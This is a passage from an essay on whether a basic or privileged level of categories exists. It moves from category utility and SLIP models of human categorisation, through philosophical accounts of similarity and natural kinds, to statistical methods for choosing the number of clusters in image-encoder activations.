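Experiments on guessing suggest that people match probabilities: if 60% of newspapers have a picture on the front, they guess "picture" about 60% of the time. Somebody who knows only the overall frequency P(f) therefore guesses that the feature is present with probability P(f). It really is present with probability P(f), so the chance of a correct guess of this kind is P(f)². Once they know that the object belongs to c, the chance rises to P(f|c)². The gain matters only when an object does belong to c, which happens with probability P(c). Adding up the gains for all the features gives the category utility:

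CU(c) = P(c) × Σ [P(f|c)² − P(f)²]

Corter and Gluck illustrate this with tabloids, which they suppose make up a third of all newspapers. If 90% of tabloids have a picture on the front, compared with 60% of newspapers in general, that feature contributes 0.33 × (0.81 − 0.36), or about 0.15. Black ink contributes nothing because every newspaper uses it, whether or not it is a tabloid. A category therefore scores higher when it is common and when its members are similar to one another but different from the wider set. Replacing each squared probability with that probability times its logarithm gives an information-theoretic version, which ranks categories almost identically.

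For the eight tools, the squared overall frequencies add up to 1.375. (The two functions each occur in half the tools, the twelve shapes in a quarter, and the eight single-tool features in an eighth.) The three levels then work out as follows:

- **Pounder:** 0.5 × (2.75 − 1.375) = 0.688
- **Hammer:** 0.25 × (4.5 − 1.375) = 0.781
- **Single hammer:** 0.125 × (5 − 1.375) = 0.453

The middle level scores highest, consistent with the results from people. These figures count only correct guesses that a feature is present. Also counting correct guesses that a feature is absent would double all three figures, because the tools all have the same number of features.

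A program can also use a formula with a peak to group objects. Douglas Fisher's COBWEB, built in 1987, looks for the division of a set of objects that gives the highest average category utility.

### How well category utility fits human data

Corter and Gluck first tried the formula on ordinary categories. They used attribute lists for fruit, furniture and musical instruments that Rosch's students had produced and Tversky and Hemenway (1984) had published. Each hierarchy had three basic categories (apple, peach and grapes for fruit), with two subordinate categories under each. Average category utility was higher at the basic level than at the subordinate level in all three hierarchies (1.13 against 0.69 for fruit), and each of the nine basic categories scored higher than the category above it and those below it.

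This result is weaker than it looks, because "fruit" was bound to score zero. The calculation assumed that nothing existed except the six kinds of fruit, so learning that something was a fruit gave no information. Corter and Gluck therefore added an invented category to each hierarchy, the same size as the original but with no features in common with it. The basic level then scored highest in only five of the nine cases. All three kinds of furniture still scored highest, but "drum" scored below "musical instrument", and apple, peach and grapes scored below "fruit". They argued that a total lack of overlap was unrealistic, since other foods are also sweet and eaten. When they gave the invented category two of the features of fruit, the basic level scored highest again for apple and peach.

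All three calculations used the same list of features for an apple and differed only in their assumptions about what else exists. Gluck and Corter count this sensitivity to context as an advantage, because the usefulness of a category does vary with the situation. But it means that anyone who wants the formula to single out one level has to choose those assumptions too.

Artificial categories gave a cleaner test because the experimenter chooses the features. Besides the tools, Corter and Gluck used an experiment by Hoffmann and Ziessler in which three groups each learned a different hierarchy of eight drawings. The drawings varied in outline, interior symbol and bottom edge, and the hierarchies differed in which levels shared these features. People were fastest at the top level of one hierarchy, the middle of another and the bottom of the third. Category utility was highest at the level where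 people were fastest in two of the hierarchies, and tied between the top and middle levels in the other.

### Changing the feature list

Now keep the eight tools in the same categories and change only the number of features at each level. Suppose that each top category has s distinctive features, each middle category m and each single tool o. Category utility is then:

- **Top:** s/4 + m/8 + o/16
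- **Middle:** s/8 + 3m/16 + 3o/32
- **Bottom:** s/16 + 3m/32 + 7o/64

| Distinctive features (top, middle, bottom) | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 1 | 0.688 | **0.781** | 0.453 |
| 3, 1, 1 | **0.938** | 0.656 | 0.391 |
| 1, 1, 12 | 1.125 | 1.438 | **1.469** |

The middle level scores higher than the top when 2m + o > 4s, and the bottom scores higher than the middle when o > 4s + 6m. Unlike summed cue validity, category utility therefore has a peak, so it passes the first of the five tests. But the analyst can put that peak at any of the three levels by choosing which features to list. For example, if each middle category has only one shape listed, replacing the single feature "cuts" with a sharp edge, a thin blade and a warning label would be enough to make "cutter" the best category.

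The second inequality also shows how hard it is for the lowest level to come out as basic. With three shapes per middle category, each tool would need 23 features of its own. Gosselin and Schyns regard this as a fundamental bias. They took the numbers of features that Tanaka and Taylor's dog experts and birdwatchers had listed in their own subjects (roughly 8 at the top level, 10 more in the middle and 10 more at the bottom) and assumed that contrasting categories shared none of them. They calculated that each of the lowest categories would need at least 29 extra features to fit the experts' response times. In the eight-object hierarchy, 29 is just enough to put "sparrow" above "animal", and it would take 82 to equal "bird".

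The formula does little better with novices, who listed about 8, 12 and 7 features. For the same hierarchy, it gives 3.94 for the top level and 3.91 for the middle, so "animal" scores slightly higher than "dog", although novices recognise dogs faster as dogs. It fails to pick out the level novices prefer even though people supplied the features themselves.

Across eight experiments, Gosselin and Schyns found that category utility correctly placed 12 of 24 levels in order of how fast people were at them, while Jones's counting rule correctly placed 20. That scoring is a little harsh, because Corter and Gluck offered category utility as a way to find the best level, not to rank the others. But category utility also failed to identify the best level in an experiment where people were fastest at the lowest level.

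### SLIP and the number of checks

Gosselin and Schyns's own model is based on speed rather than usefulness. They published a first version in 1997 and a fuller one, SLIP (Strategy Length and Internal Practicability), in *The Determinants of Basic-Level Performance* (2000). It describes an ideal categoriser that checks as few features as possible but whose attention sometimes slips.

Strategy length is the smallest number of checks that settles the matter. To find your pink Porsche in a car park that also holds a pink Toyota and a lime Porsche, you have to check both colour and shape, so the length is two. Internal practicability is how easy each check is. A check is easier if several features would do equally well, and harder if the feature might be in any of several places. When all the checks are equally easy, the expected number of attempts is

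t = n / ψ, where ψ = C(1 − S) + C × S × R

Here n is the strategy length and C is one divided by the number of places the feature might be. S is the chance that attention slips, set at 0.5, and R is the chance that a random glance lands on a useful feature. In the tools example, one check is always enough and C is 1. Three of a hammer's five features identify it as a hammer, so R is 0.6 and t is 1.25. Only one feature identifies it as a pounder and only one as that particular hammer, so t is 1.67 for both. The model correctly predicts that the middle level is fastest, but it wrongly predicts a tie between the other two.

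Gosselin and Schyns then tested each ingredient on strings of simple three-dimensional shapes, using categories at two levels. Participants memorised which shapes defined each category, then saw a category name followed by an object and said whether they matched. When higher categories were defined by one shape and lower ones by two, participants took 896 milliseconds at the higher level and 1,256 at the lower. When lower categories needed one shape and higher ones two, they took 948 milliseconds at the lower level and 1,240 at the higher. Giving a level three interchangeable shapes instead of one also made it the faster of the two, whether it was the higher or the lower. In a further experiment, the lower level was faster at first, but the higher level became faster when the lower level's defining shape could appear in any of four positions.

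SLIP predicted the pattern in all seven conditions, Jones's counting rule in five and category utility in four. Gosselin and Schyns designed the conditions around SLIP's two ingredients, so SLIP was likely to have some advantage, but the reversals are large. They also point out a bias in the older evidence. In 22 published experiments they had modelled earlier, the usual order was middle, then top, then bottom, and a model that always predicted that order would be right 58% of the time without using the features. Gosselin (2000), in *Why Do We SLIP to the Basic Level*, extended the tests from confirming names to producing them.

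SLIP does not privilege any level either. When one check is always enough, its fastest level is the one with the most distinctive features. Across the three lists in the table, that level moves from middle to top to bottom, as does the peak of category utility.

### Do people choose features freely?

A defender of the basic level can reply that this dependence on features is desirable. Rosch's approach is structuralist, meaning that it explains preferred categories by how attributes are distributed over objects. If cutters really had many features in common and hammers few, "cutter" would be the better category, and a formula that ignored the change would be wrong. On this view, the three lists in the table describe different ways the world could be, and perceivers can't choose which one is true.

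The level people prefer changes with the features. Murphy (1991), in *Parts in object concepts*, tested the tools from the 1982 study in black and white and in two coloured versions. In black and white, people were fastest at the middle level, by 51 milliseconds over the bottom and 170 over the top. When each middle category also had its own colour and texture, the lead over the bottom grew to 278 milliseconds. When colour, texture, size and type of edge distinguished the top categories instead, the middle level lost its lead over the top (881 milliseconds against 854, not a reliable difference). Gosselin and Schyns calculate that category utility correctly predicts the order of all three levels in both coloured versions.

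Some evidence also suggests that different people notice much the same features. Murphy cut a further set of patterns out of coloured paper and asked eight students to list what they saw. The tidied lists had 1 feature for the top categories, 6.75 for the middle ones and 7.62 for the lowest. By Gosselin and Schyns's count, Murphy had built in 1 feature at the top, 3 more in the middle and 1 more at the bottom. The students found nearly twice as many new features in the middle as the design contained, but category utility is highest at the middle level with either list. Tversky and Hemenway suggest why features might also gather at one level in everyday objects. The attributes people list for basic categories are mostly parts, such as the seat of a chair, and parts often show what a thing can do. Murphy's paper patterns had hardly any parts and still produced a basic level, so parts can't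 be the whole explanation.

The reply answers the charge that feature lists are arbitrary better than it shows that the formulas themselves find the basic level. If people's eyes and interests determine which features are listed, they also do much to single out a level before any formula is applied.

Counting features remains a problem even when everyone agrees on what they see. Murphy asks whether size is just one feature, and how many features the seat of a chair has. Category utility gives every listed feature equal weight and adds features up even when they always occur together, so listing "has a seat" and "can be sat on" separately raises the score of "chair". Corter and Gluck accept that some features are more noticeable than others and say that weights would be easy to add. Anyone who adds them would have to justify them, which raises the question of whether some properties count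 for more than others by nature.

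## Which properties count: similarity and natural kinds

Category utility favours different levels depending on which features the analyst lists. The analyst can't avoid this choice by listing every property. In the 1960s, Satosi Watanabe, a physicist who worked on pattern recognition, proved that if all properties count equally, every pair of things is equally similar. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because it makes the duckling as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

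### The ugly duckling theorem

Two yes-or-no features, "red" and "bird", are enough to tell apart a robin, a sparrow, a red post box and a green bench (counting the robin as red). A predicate is anything that could be true or false of each object, and two predicates count as the same if they are true of the same objects. Each predicate either covers or excludes each of the four objects, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates. All of them can be expressed using "red", "bird", "and", "or" and "not".

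A predicate that the robin and the sparrow share has to cover both of them. It can include or leave out each of the other two objects, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 shared predicates. Every other pair also shares four predicates, including the robin and the bench, which differ in both of the original features.

| Objects covered | Predicates shared by robin and sparrow | Predicates shared by robin and bench |
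|---|---|---|
| Only those two | is a bird | is a red bird, or is neither red nor a bird |
| Those two and the post box | is a bird or red | is red or not a bird |
| Those two and the remaining object | is a bird or not red | is a bird or not red |
| All four | is red or not red | is red or not red |

Of the 16 predicates for four objects, any pair shares four. Another four are true of the first object only, four of the second only, and four of neither. If resemblance is the number of shared predicates divided by the number true of at least one of the pair, every pair has a resemblance of 4/12, or one third. With n objects there are 2ⁿ predicates, and each pair shares 2ⁿ⁻². In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson proves a version in which n counts the most specific possible predicates instead of the objects, so the result doesn't depend on what happens to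 exist.

The predicate "is a red bird, or is neither red nor a bird" looks contrived only because the example started from "red" and "bird", which weakens the natural objection that it shouldn't count. Suppose a language had a single basic word, "matching", for that predicate, and also had the word "red". Its speakers would have to define a bird as something that is either both matching and red or neither, so "bird" would look contrived to them.

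In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) groups his theorem with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds. Something is "grue" if it is green and first examined before some future date, or blue and not examined by then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but expecting later emeralds to be green is different from expecting them to be grue. Quine (1969) says we expect them to be green because green emeralds form a kind, but he considers the general notions of similarity and kind scientifically dubious.

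The theorem matters in practice to anyone who builds a system to recognise images. With k yes-or-no features there are 2 to the power 2ᵏ logical combinations of them, or more than four billion for five features. 37steps, a blog on pattern recognition, points out that adding all these combinations to the original features makes every pair of distinguishable objects equally different. The designer therefore needs some prior idea of which features matter.

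### Goodman on similarity

Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, reaches the same count by treating each class of things as a property. Any two things are similar if sharing one property is enough, and no two things are similar if they must share every property. Counting shared properties doesn't help either, because every pair shares the same number. Goodman draws the broader conclusion that a claim of similarity is incomplete until someone specifies the respect in which the two things are similar.

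Goodman thinks similarity is worse off than motion, which physicists still talk about even though it also needs a frame of reference. "The train is moving relative to the platform" completes the statement "the train is moving", whereas "these two things are similar in being red" says only that both are red, so the word "similar" adds nothing. Nor can we define a shared quality as whatever a set of mutually similar things have in common. Goodman imagines three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three.

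He allows that people could count only the important properties, or weight properties by importance, but objects that importance changes with the person and the situation. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about who owns them and where they are going. In another example, two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds red liquid. The first two seem more alike until a thirsty person learns that the first contains water, the second hydrochloric acid and the third water with a drop of vegetable dye. That person would then group the first glass with the third. A photograph of the glasses would support the first grouping but not the second, so even an ideal set of visual concepts might not match the kinds that matter for other purposes.

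Goodman extends the point to prediction. Any new measurement will resemble the earlier ones in lying on some curve that passes through them all, so the principle that "the future will be like the past" doesn't rule out any prediction. This matters for the fifth test, inference to new cases. A level can't be privileged merely because the members of its categories are similar, since the members of any class are similar in some respect.

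The argument shows that overall similarity depends on which properties are selected and how they are weighted. It doesn't show that all weightings are equally good, or that people's weightings vary as freely as Goodman suggests. The students in Rosch's naming task kept using basic names even when narrower names would have suited the pictures better. Goodman accepts that if many laboratory methods produce closely matching maps of a sensory quality such as hue, distance on the map is a fair standard of similarity for that quality. But he denies that this provides a constant measure of similarity for whole objects, which have many qualities.

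### Weighting the predicates

Blumson accepts the theorem but gives up the assumption that resemblance depends on the number of shared properties. He holds that it depends on their total weight. In the example, suppose "bird" has weight 3, "red" has weight 1 and the other 14 predicates have weight 0. The robin and the sparrow then share 3 of the 4 units of weight that belong to either of them, the robin and the post box share 1 of 4, and the robin and the bench share none. Swapping the weights of "bird" and "red" makes the robin more like the post box than like the sparrow.

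The weights could reflect human interests, as Goodman thought, or something objective. Blumson asks how far logic alone can determine them. He proposes that a property should weigh at least as much as any property it entails. Being red and round contributes more to resemblance than being red, which contributes more than being red or round. Logic can't determine much beyond this. For example, "red or orange" should weigh more than "yellow or purple" because red things look like orange ones, but we can't learn that from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not".

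Under Blumson's condition, weight can stay level or rise as kinds become more specific, but it can never fall, because being a robin entails being a bird, and being a bird entails being an animal. The first test therefore can't single out "bird" by a peak in weight. Two robins resemble each other more than two birds picked at random, and a measure of resemblance ought to reflect that, but for the same reason it will never give a middle level more weight than a finer one.

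### Lewis's natural properties

David Lewis thought some properties are more natural than others, whether or not anyone takes an interest in them. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, uses "property" for any class of things, including one made up of a robin, a bench and the Moon. Properties in this sense "carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well". Lewis counts only a small minority as natural, namely those that make things resemble one another and give them their causal powers.

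Lewis's main argument comes from science. On his account, the laws of nature are the regularities in whichever true description of the world best combines simplicity with informativeness. But simplicity depends on vocabulary. Someone could invent a predicate F that applies only to things in a world where a given theory holds, and then state the whole theory as "everything is F". Unless some vocabularies are better than others, any theory can be made this simple. Lewis therefore requires that the basic terms refer to perfectly natural properties. He also discusses the finding that neutrinos are not all alike. On his view, physicists discovered that a natural property distinguishes different neutrinos, since it was never in doubt that they belong to different classes.

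Taken strictly, this view privileges a level far below any visual concept. Lewis looked to physics for the perfectly natural properties, such as the charges and masses of particles. He doubted that even "red" names a genuine universal, a repeatable entity that might make a property perfectly natural. Jonathan Schaffer has objected that ordinary objects don't typically resemble each other in respects like charge. Two robins look alike because of their shape and plumage.

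Lewis can reply that naturalness comes in degrees. "Metallic" is fairly natural because a close-knit family of more basic properties underlies it, and "bird" and "robin" might qualify too. He later suggested that a property is more natural the more simply we can define it from the perfectly natural ones. Nobody can write out such a definition for "bird", so it is hard to say whether "bird" is more natural than "robin", let alone whether either is at the most natural level of description. Eddon and Meacham (2015), in *No Work For a Theory of Universals*, examine versions of Lewis's theory of laws that do without perfectly natural properties, and extend the strategy to his accounts of causation and reference.

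A more direct way to shorten the list of properties is to ban the gerrymandered ones by rule. Blumson finds that such rules tend to let in too much or too little. Requiring only that something satisfies the predicate removes just one of the 16 properties in the example, and every pair still shares four. The philosopher David Armstrong ruled out negative and disjunctive ("or") properties but allowed conjunctive ("and") ones that something has. Suppose "bird" and "red" are both real properties. A robin has both, so "red bird" is real too. But "is a bird" is logically equivalent to "is a bird or a red bird", which the rule forbids because it joins two real properties with "or". The rule therefore implies that nothing can have more than one property, so no two different things share any.

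Keeping only the most specific predicates has the same result. Being red means being scarlet or crimson or some other shade, and being a bird means belonging to one of the bird species. A rule that excludes properties defined with "or" therefore makes the finest available distinctions the privileged level. Anyone who wants to keep "bird" needs a reason to treat it as more than a list of species.

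### Boyd's property clusters

Richard Boyd's theory, developed in the late 1980s and the 1990s, offers such a reason. On his view, many natural kinds are homeostatic property clusters, which are sets of properties that tend to occur together because some causal mechanism keeps them together. No single property has to be present in every member, so a robin with a mutation that leaves its breast white is still a robin.

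The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses biological species to illustrate Boyd's theory. European robins have orange-red breasts, thin bills and a characteristic song. They keep these traits because they mate with one another, inherit their genes from a common pool and face similar pressures from predators and climate. Rosch had described attributes as coming in bundles with gaps between them. Boyd's theory adds a cause for each bundle, which helps with Goodman's point about prediction. The next robin could resemble earlier ones in countless ways, but we should expect the resemblances that the mechanism sustains. No such mechanism keeps the members of "robin or bench" alike, so a discovery about one tells us little about the next.

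But a mechanism of this kind can operate at several levels at once. Birds in general share feathers, beaks and hard-shelled eggs. They inherited these from common ancestors and have kept them partly because it is hard to change one aspect of an embryo's development without disturbing others. A robin therefore belongs to three property clusters: its species, "bird" and "vertebrate". The species cluster supports predictions about song, and the "bird" cluster supports predictions about eggs, including those of species nobody has studied. Boyd's realism about kinds therefore does not yield one privileged level.

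A defender of species might answer that interbreeding is a mechanism at work now, while birds are united mostly by their history. That would give the species level a special status, but other levels also have mechanisms at work now. Local populations interbreed too, which produces some clusters below the species. The developmental processes that give a robin feathers are as active now as those that give it a red breast. And many microbes reproduce without mating, so something else must hold their species together.

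The theory rules out many candidates. For example, no mechanism holds together the birds that weigh an even number of grams. Red birds are a less obvious case, since a cardinal and a robin are red for partly different reasons and share little else that other birds lack. The theory may therefore leave a few dozen serious candidates between "robin" and "animal", out of an astronomical number of possible classes, and give no reason to choose one over the others. It also leaves out much of what people want from visual concepts. "Striped" and "red" describe how things look, and tigers and deckchairs have stripes for unrelated reasons.

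### Dennett's real patterns

Daniel Dennett's test for what is real makes no reference to mechanisms, so it can apply to stripes as well as species. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) is mainly about whether beliefs are real, but it begins with pictures. Dennett printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, which gives five black squares. He then added different amounts of random noise to the frames. A bit map, which records each dot separately, takes 900 bits. Describing the squares and then listing the dots that don't fit usually takes fewer.

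Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data that uses it is shorter than the bit map. Standard information theory shows how noise erodes the saving. If a fraction q of the dots are wrong, then even with the best code, specifying which ones takes about

900 × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)] bits.

That comes to 73 bits when 1% of the dots are wrong, 730 when a quarter are, and the full 900 when half are. Describing the squares takes perhaps a few dozen more bits, so using the pattern still shortens the description at 25% noise but not at 50%.

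A viewer's eyes and training determine which patterns are easy to see, but not which patterns are there. Dennett points out that if we rewrote the dots of a noisy frame as a string of digits and letters, the same information would look random to us. Expert chess players can take in a whole position from a real game at a glance, but they do much worse when the pieces are placed at random.

Several levels of description can pass this test at once. Someone could describe a noise-free frame as ninety columns, each entirely black or entirely white, which takes about 90 bits, or as five squares, which takes fewer. Both descriptions are shorter than the bit map, so both patterns are real. Dennett makes a similar point with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Some groups of cells, called gliders, keep returning to the same shape as they travel. Tracking a glider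 takes much less computation than tracking its cells, but the cells still exist, and applying their rules gives exact predictions when gliders collide.

A stricter test would accept only the shortest description. This would single out a best description, but that description would probably use more than one level. The students in Rosch's experiments listed about 14 attributes for birds and about 16 for each species. A catalogue that describes 20 species separately would therefore have 320 entries. If it lists the 14 shared attributes once under "bird" and two more under each species, it has only 54, plus a note that each species is a bird. The shortest catalogue therefore uses both levels.

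The shortest description also depends on the language, which is the problem Lewis raised about simplicity. The crudest trick is to give a frame a short private name. Dennett blocks this by requiring a system that can describe every possible frame. If every frame has a name, the longest name needs 900 bits, so naming saves nothing overall. A general system can still reserve short codes for a few chosen frames. One language can shorten a description relative to another by at most the length of a program that translates between them. That length is fixed, so the choice of language matters less as the data grow, but it may determine which description of a single photograph is shortest.

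People also rarely want an exact copy. Dennett notes that for many purposes it is enough to know that a frame contains the squares with 25% noise, without knowing which dots are wrong. Somebody who wants to know whether a photograph shows a bird can likewise treat the colour of its breast as noise, while somebody who wants to know the species can't. Although the data determine how much each description compresses them, the user decides which details can safely be lost. Gładziejewski (2025) argues in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image* that human learning itself extracts real patterns from sensory data, which would help to explain why common sense recognises the objects it does. In work on natural latents, which are summaries of data that different learners might be bound to share, a summary must do more than compress the data.

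### Dupré's promiscuous realism

John Dupré argues that there are many legitimate ways to divide the world into kinds, a view he calls promiscuous realism. These classifications often cut across one another, and each can follow real divisions. On his view, our interests determine which classification to use, but whether it works depends on what the world is like.

Vultures can be classified in two ways, each of which supports predictions that the other would miss. The vultures of Europe, Africa and Asia belong to a different lineage from those of the Americas, and the two groups evolved their similarities separately. A biologist tracing ancestry therefore has to separate them. An ecologist who studies what happens to carcasses has good reason to group them together, because both soar, find dead animals and eat them. Neither classification is a convention in the way that driving on the left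 is, because an animal's ancestry and diet don't depend on what scientists agree.

One worry about promiscuous realism is that it would count any class as a natural kind. Shoppers have an interest in footwear under $100, for example, so that class might qualify. Magnus discusses promiscuous realism in a chapter of *Scientific Enquiry and Natural Kinds* called "The menace of triviality". One defence is to require that a kind have some explanatory power. Cheap shoes have little in common beyond being shoes and being cheap, so the class supports hardly any predictions beyond its definition. Barberousse, Longy and colleagues (2020) place both Dupré's view and Boyd's among the theories that focus on explanatory or predictive power. It is unclear how much power is enough, but the requirement excludes most of Watanabe's predicates.

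Promiscuous realism implies that the question of which level is privileged is incomplete until someone specifies a purpose, at which point it may have a definite answer. "Bird" is a better level than "robin" for explaining why a robin's egg has a hard shell, because the explanation is the same for every bird, but "robin" is better for explaining the robin's song. Such a level passes the second test only in part, because it depends on the question being asked, though not on arbitrary settings.

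This also explains why the students named birds at one level and reasoned about them at another. A listener usually needs only the word "bird" to know which thing in the garden someone means. A disease is more likely to spread among animals with similar bodies and habits, so "robin" is a better guide to which other animals might catch it. On Dupré's view, the students could have been right both times, and they don't have to use the same level for both purposes.

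## How many clusters: grouping image features

Rosch and Boyd both held that properties come in bundles with gaps between them. If an encoder gives similar activations to similar images, those gaps might show up in the activations, and a clustering program could find the groups without anyone listing features or stating a purpose. The program needs only a distance between each pair of images, usually the straight-line distance between their activations. The encoder's training has already determined how much each property contributes to that distance, and the ugly duckling theorem shows that some such weighting is necessary.

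### Where the number of groups comes in

In k-means, a standard method, the analyst chooses a number of groups, K, and the program places K centres among the activations, often at random. It assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. This reduces the total squared distance between the images and their centres, but the final grouping may not be the best one.

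K-means clustering returns K groups whether or not the data contain any. *MixAtlas* (2026), which chooses mixtures of training data for multimodal language models, applies it to CLIP activations with K set to 10 "as a balance between granularity and interpretability". People then looked at samples from each cluster and named it. The ten clusters include natural landscapes, close-up photography and a miscellaneous cluster. Two others contain stock photographs, each from a different picture agency, a distinction few people would put among the ten main divisions of the visual world.

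Agglomerative clustering postpones the choice of how many clusters to use. It starts with each image in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one remains. Suppose each of eight photographs has a single activation value. Two robins are at 0 and 1, two sparrows at 4 and 5, two labradors at 20 and 21, and two huskies at 24 and 25. The algorithm first joins the four pairs, then robins with sparrows and labradors with huskies, and finally birds with dogs. The resulting tree contains every level, and the analyst has to choose the number of clusters by deciding where to cut it.

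In Ward's version of the method, each merge increases the total squared distance to the group centres, and the size of that increase offers some guidance on how many groups to keep. The increase is 0.5 for each of the first four merges, 16 for each of the next two, and 800 for the last. Stopping at two groups, just before the last merge, looks sensible because the increase rises fiftyfold there, but it also rises 32-fold after the four pairs have formed.

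The total squared distance can't determine the number of groups by itself, because it falls with every added group. For the eight photographs it is 834 with one group, 34 with two, 18 with three, 2 with four, and 0 when every photograph is alone. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) describe the "statistical folklore" that the right number lies at the elbow, where the fall flattens out. Rosch's attribute counts also show an elbow rather than a peak.

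### The silhouette score

Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, proposed a score that does have a peak. For each image, let a be its average distance to the other images in its group, and b its average distance to the images in the nearest other group. The image's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means the image is much closer to its own group than to any other. A score near 0 means it could belong to either of two groups, and a negative score suggests it is in the wrong one. An image alone in its group gets 0 by convention. The analyst averages the scores over all images and keeps the number of groups with the highest average.

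For the sparrow at 4, with two groups, birds and dogs, a is 2.67 and b is 18.5, so s is 0.86. With four groups, one for each species or breed, a is 1 and b is 3.5, so s is 0.71. Averaged over all eight photographs, the score is 0.85 for two groups and 0.75 for four, and the best division is into birds and dogs.

If the dogs are moved 12 units closer to the birds, the labradors are at 8 and 9 and the huskies at 12 and 13. The average score falls to 0.60 for two groups but barely changes for four, at 0.73, so the best division is now into robins, sparrows, labradors and huskies. The distances within the birds and within the dogs are unchanged. Before the move, a photograph was on average 3 units from the rest of its half and 20 from the other half, a better ratio than the 1 and 4 for pairs. After the move, the distances are 3 and 8 for halves and 1 and 3.75 for pairs, so pairs have the better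 ratio. The score is highest at the level where groups are tightest relative to the distance between them.

The silhouette therefore passes the first of the five tests, because it can be lower both above and below the chosen level. But the peak depends on the distances, and another encoder might supply different ones. This is a serious problem for the claim that the world privileges that level. It matters less for a claim about one encoder, because the distances are then part of what the analyst is studying. The analyst still has to choose a layer and a distance measure.

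An encoder's distances also combine many kinds of similarity between images. *Kernel-Based Steering of CLIP with Vision-Language Model Preferences* (2026) separates some of them by having a model rate the similarity of dog photographs from 1 to 9 under different instructions. One instruction covers breed, build, coat colour and markings. A second covers only the palette, lighting and tone of the whole image, regardless of subject, and a third covers pose, viewpoint and framing. A black labrador and a black poodle in the same studio might score 9 under the second instruction and 3 under the first. Clustering the two sets of ratings could produce different groups and a different number of them.

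Rousseeuw warns against trusting a high average without looking at the individual scores. If seven images are identical and an eighth is very far away, separating the eighth from the rest gives an average of 0.88, even though this only isolates an outlier. The score is also defined only for two or more groups, so it can never favour leaving the images undivided, and even the highest average may be poor. When Belgian students rated how different twelve countries were, dividing the countries into three groups gave the highest average, but it was only 0.33.

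### The gap statistic

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, compare the data with data that have no groups. The analyst divides the real activations into k groups and records W, the total squared distance to the group centres. The analyst then scatters the same number of points at random over the same range, clusters them in the same way, and repeats this many times. The gap statistic is

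Gap(k) = average of log W for the random sets − log W for the real data

A large gap means that the groups k-means finds in the real data are much tighter than those it would find in data without groups. *A Data-Driven Approach to Estimating the Number of Clusters in Hierarchical Clustering* (2016) gives a rule that selects the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k + 1) minus an allowance for random error. Unlike the silhouette, this rule can select a single group.

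The table gives both scores for the eight photographs in their original positions. One set of eight evenly spaced points between 0 and 25 replaces the random sets to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Groups | Silhouette | W, photographs | W, evenly spaced points | Gap with logarithms | Gap without logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 834 | 536 | −0.44 | −298 |
| 2 | **0.85** | 34 | 128 | 1.32 | **94** |
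| 3 | 0.79 | 18 | 57 | 1.16 | 39 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2 | 26 | **2.55** | 24 |

The largest gap in the table is at four groups with logarithms and at two without them. The selection rule gives two in both cases, because it stops at the first number of groups that the next number doesn't improve on. *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (2011) argues for dropping the logarithm, especially when some clusters are much more spread out than others. It also cites findings that the usual version tends to overestimate the number of clusters and can fail when clusters differ in density.

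This is a weak result on the second test, whether the peak survives changes in the analyst's settings. Two groups score best under some versions of the calculation and four under others, but three never does. These scores reflect two real gaps in the data, but which gap scores higher depends on the settings.

### Stability under resampling

Another approach tests whether the groups are stable, which requires no definition of a good group. If the groups are really there, a program should find much the same ones in a slightly different sample. Von Luxburg's *Clustering stability* (2010) sets out the usual procedure. For each candidate K, the analyst makes many altered copies of the data, for example by drawing random subsets or adding noise, and clusters each copy into K groups. The analyst then measures how much the results disagree, for example by matching the labels of two results as well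 as possible and calculating the share of images that still change groups. The analyst chooses the K with the least disagreement.

Three groups would be unstable for the eight photographs. The program can split the birds and keep the dogs together, or do the reverse. Both arrangements have the same total of 18, so small changes in the sample would determine which one results. Two groups and four groups each have a single best arrangement, so stability can support more than one level. *Resampling Method For Unsupervised Estimation Of Cluster Validity* allows for this by looking for local maxima of stability, and there can be several.

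In a review, von Luxburg notes that disagreement between clusterings tends to grow with K even when the data have no groups, so the scores need correcting, and that researchers have not compared the available corrections thoroughly. She also notes that altering the data too much destroys their structure, while altering them too little makes every K look stable.

A more basic problem comes from a theorem that von Luxburg proved with Shai Ben-David and others. Given enough data, a version of k-means that always finds the best arrangement is stable for every K that has a single best arrangement, whether or not K matches the number of groups. For example, if two of three groups lie close together, asking for two groups will merge the close ones every time. Only ties for the best arrangement make this version unstable, and real data are rarely symmetrical enough to produce exact ties.

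In practice, k-means starts from random centres, which helps reveal when K is too large. The extra centre lands in a different group on different runs, so the results disagree. When K is too small, the results may or may not disagree. In von Luxburg's example with three groups and K set to 2, they are stable if the groups are equal in size but unstable if one holds 60% of the data. Stability is therefore better at showing that a level is too fine than that it is too coarse. For the granularity problem, a stable merger may not even be a mistake, since merging "bird" and "dog" gives "animal".

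Von Luxburg is cautiously optimistic about the method for data with roughly ten compact, well-separated groups. The theory offers little support beyond that, and von Luxburg calls the question of whether a data set contains 100 clusters or 105 "pretty useless." Many image collections contain hundreds of kinds of object.

### Kleinberg's theorem and the reply

Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, asked what any clustering procedure should satisfy if it takes only distances and returns groups. The theorem concerns three requirements:

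- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the groups unchanged.
- **Richness:** for every possible grouping, some set of distances produces it.
- **Consistency:** if no distance within a group grows and no distance between groups shrinks, the groups stay the same.

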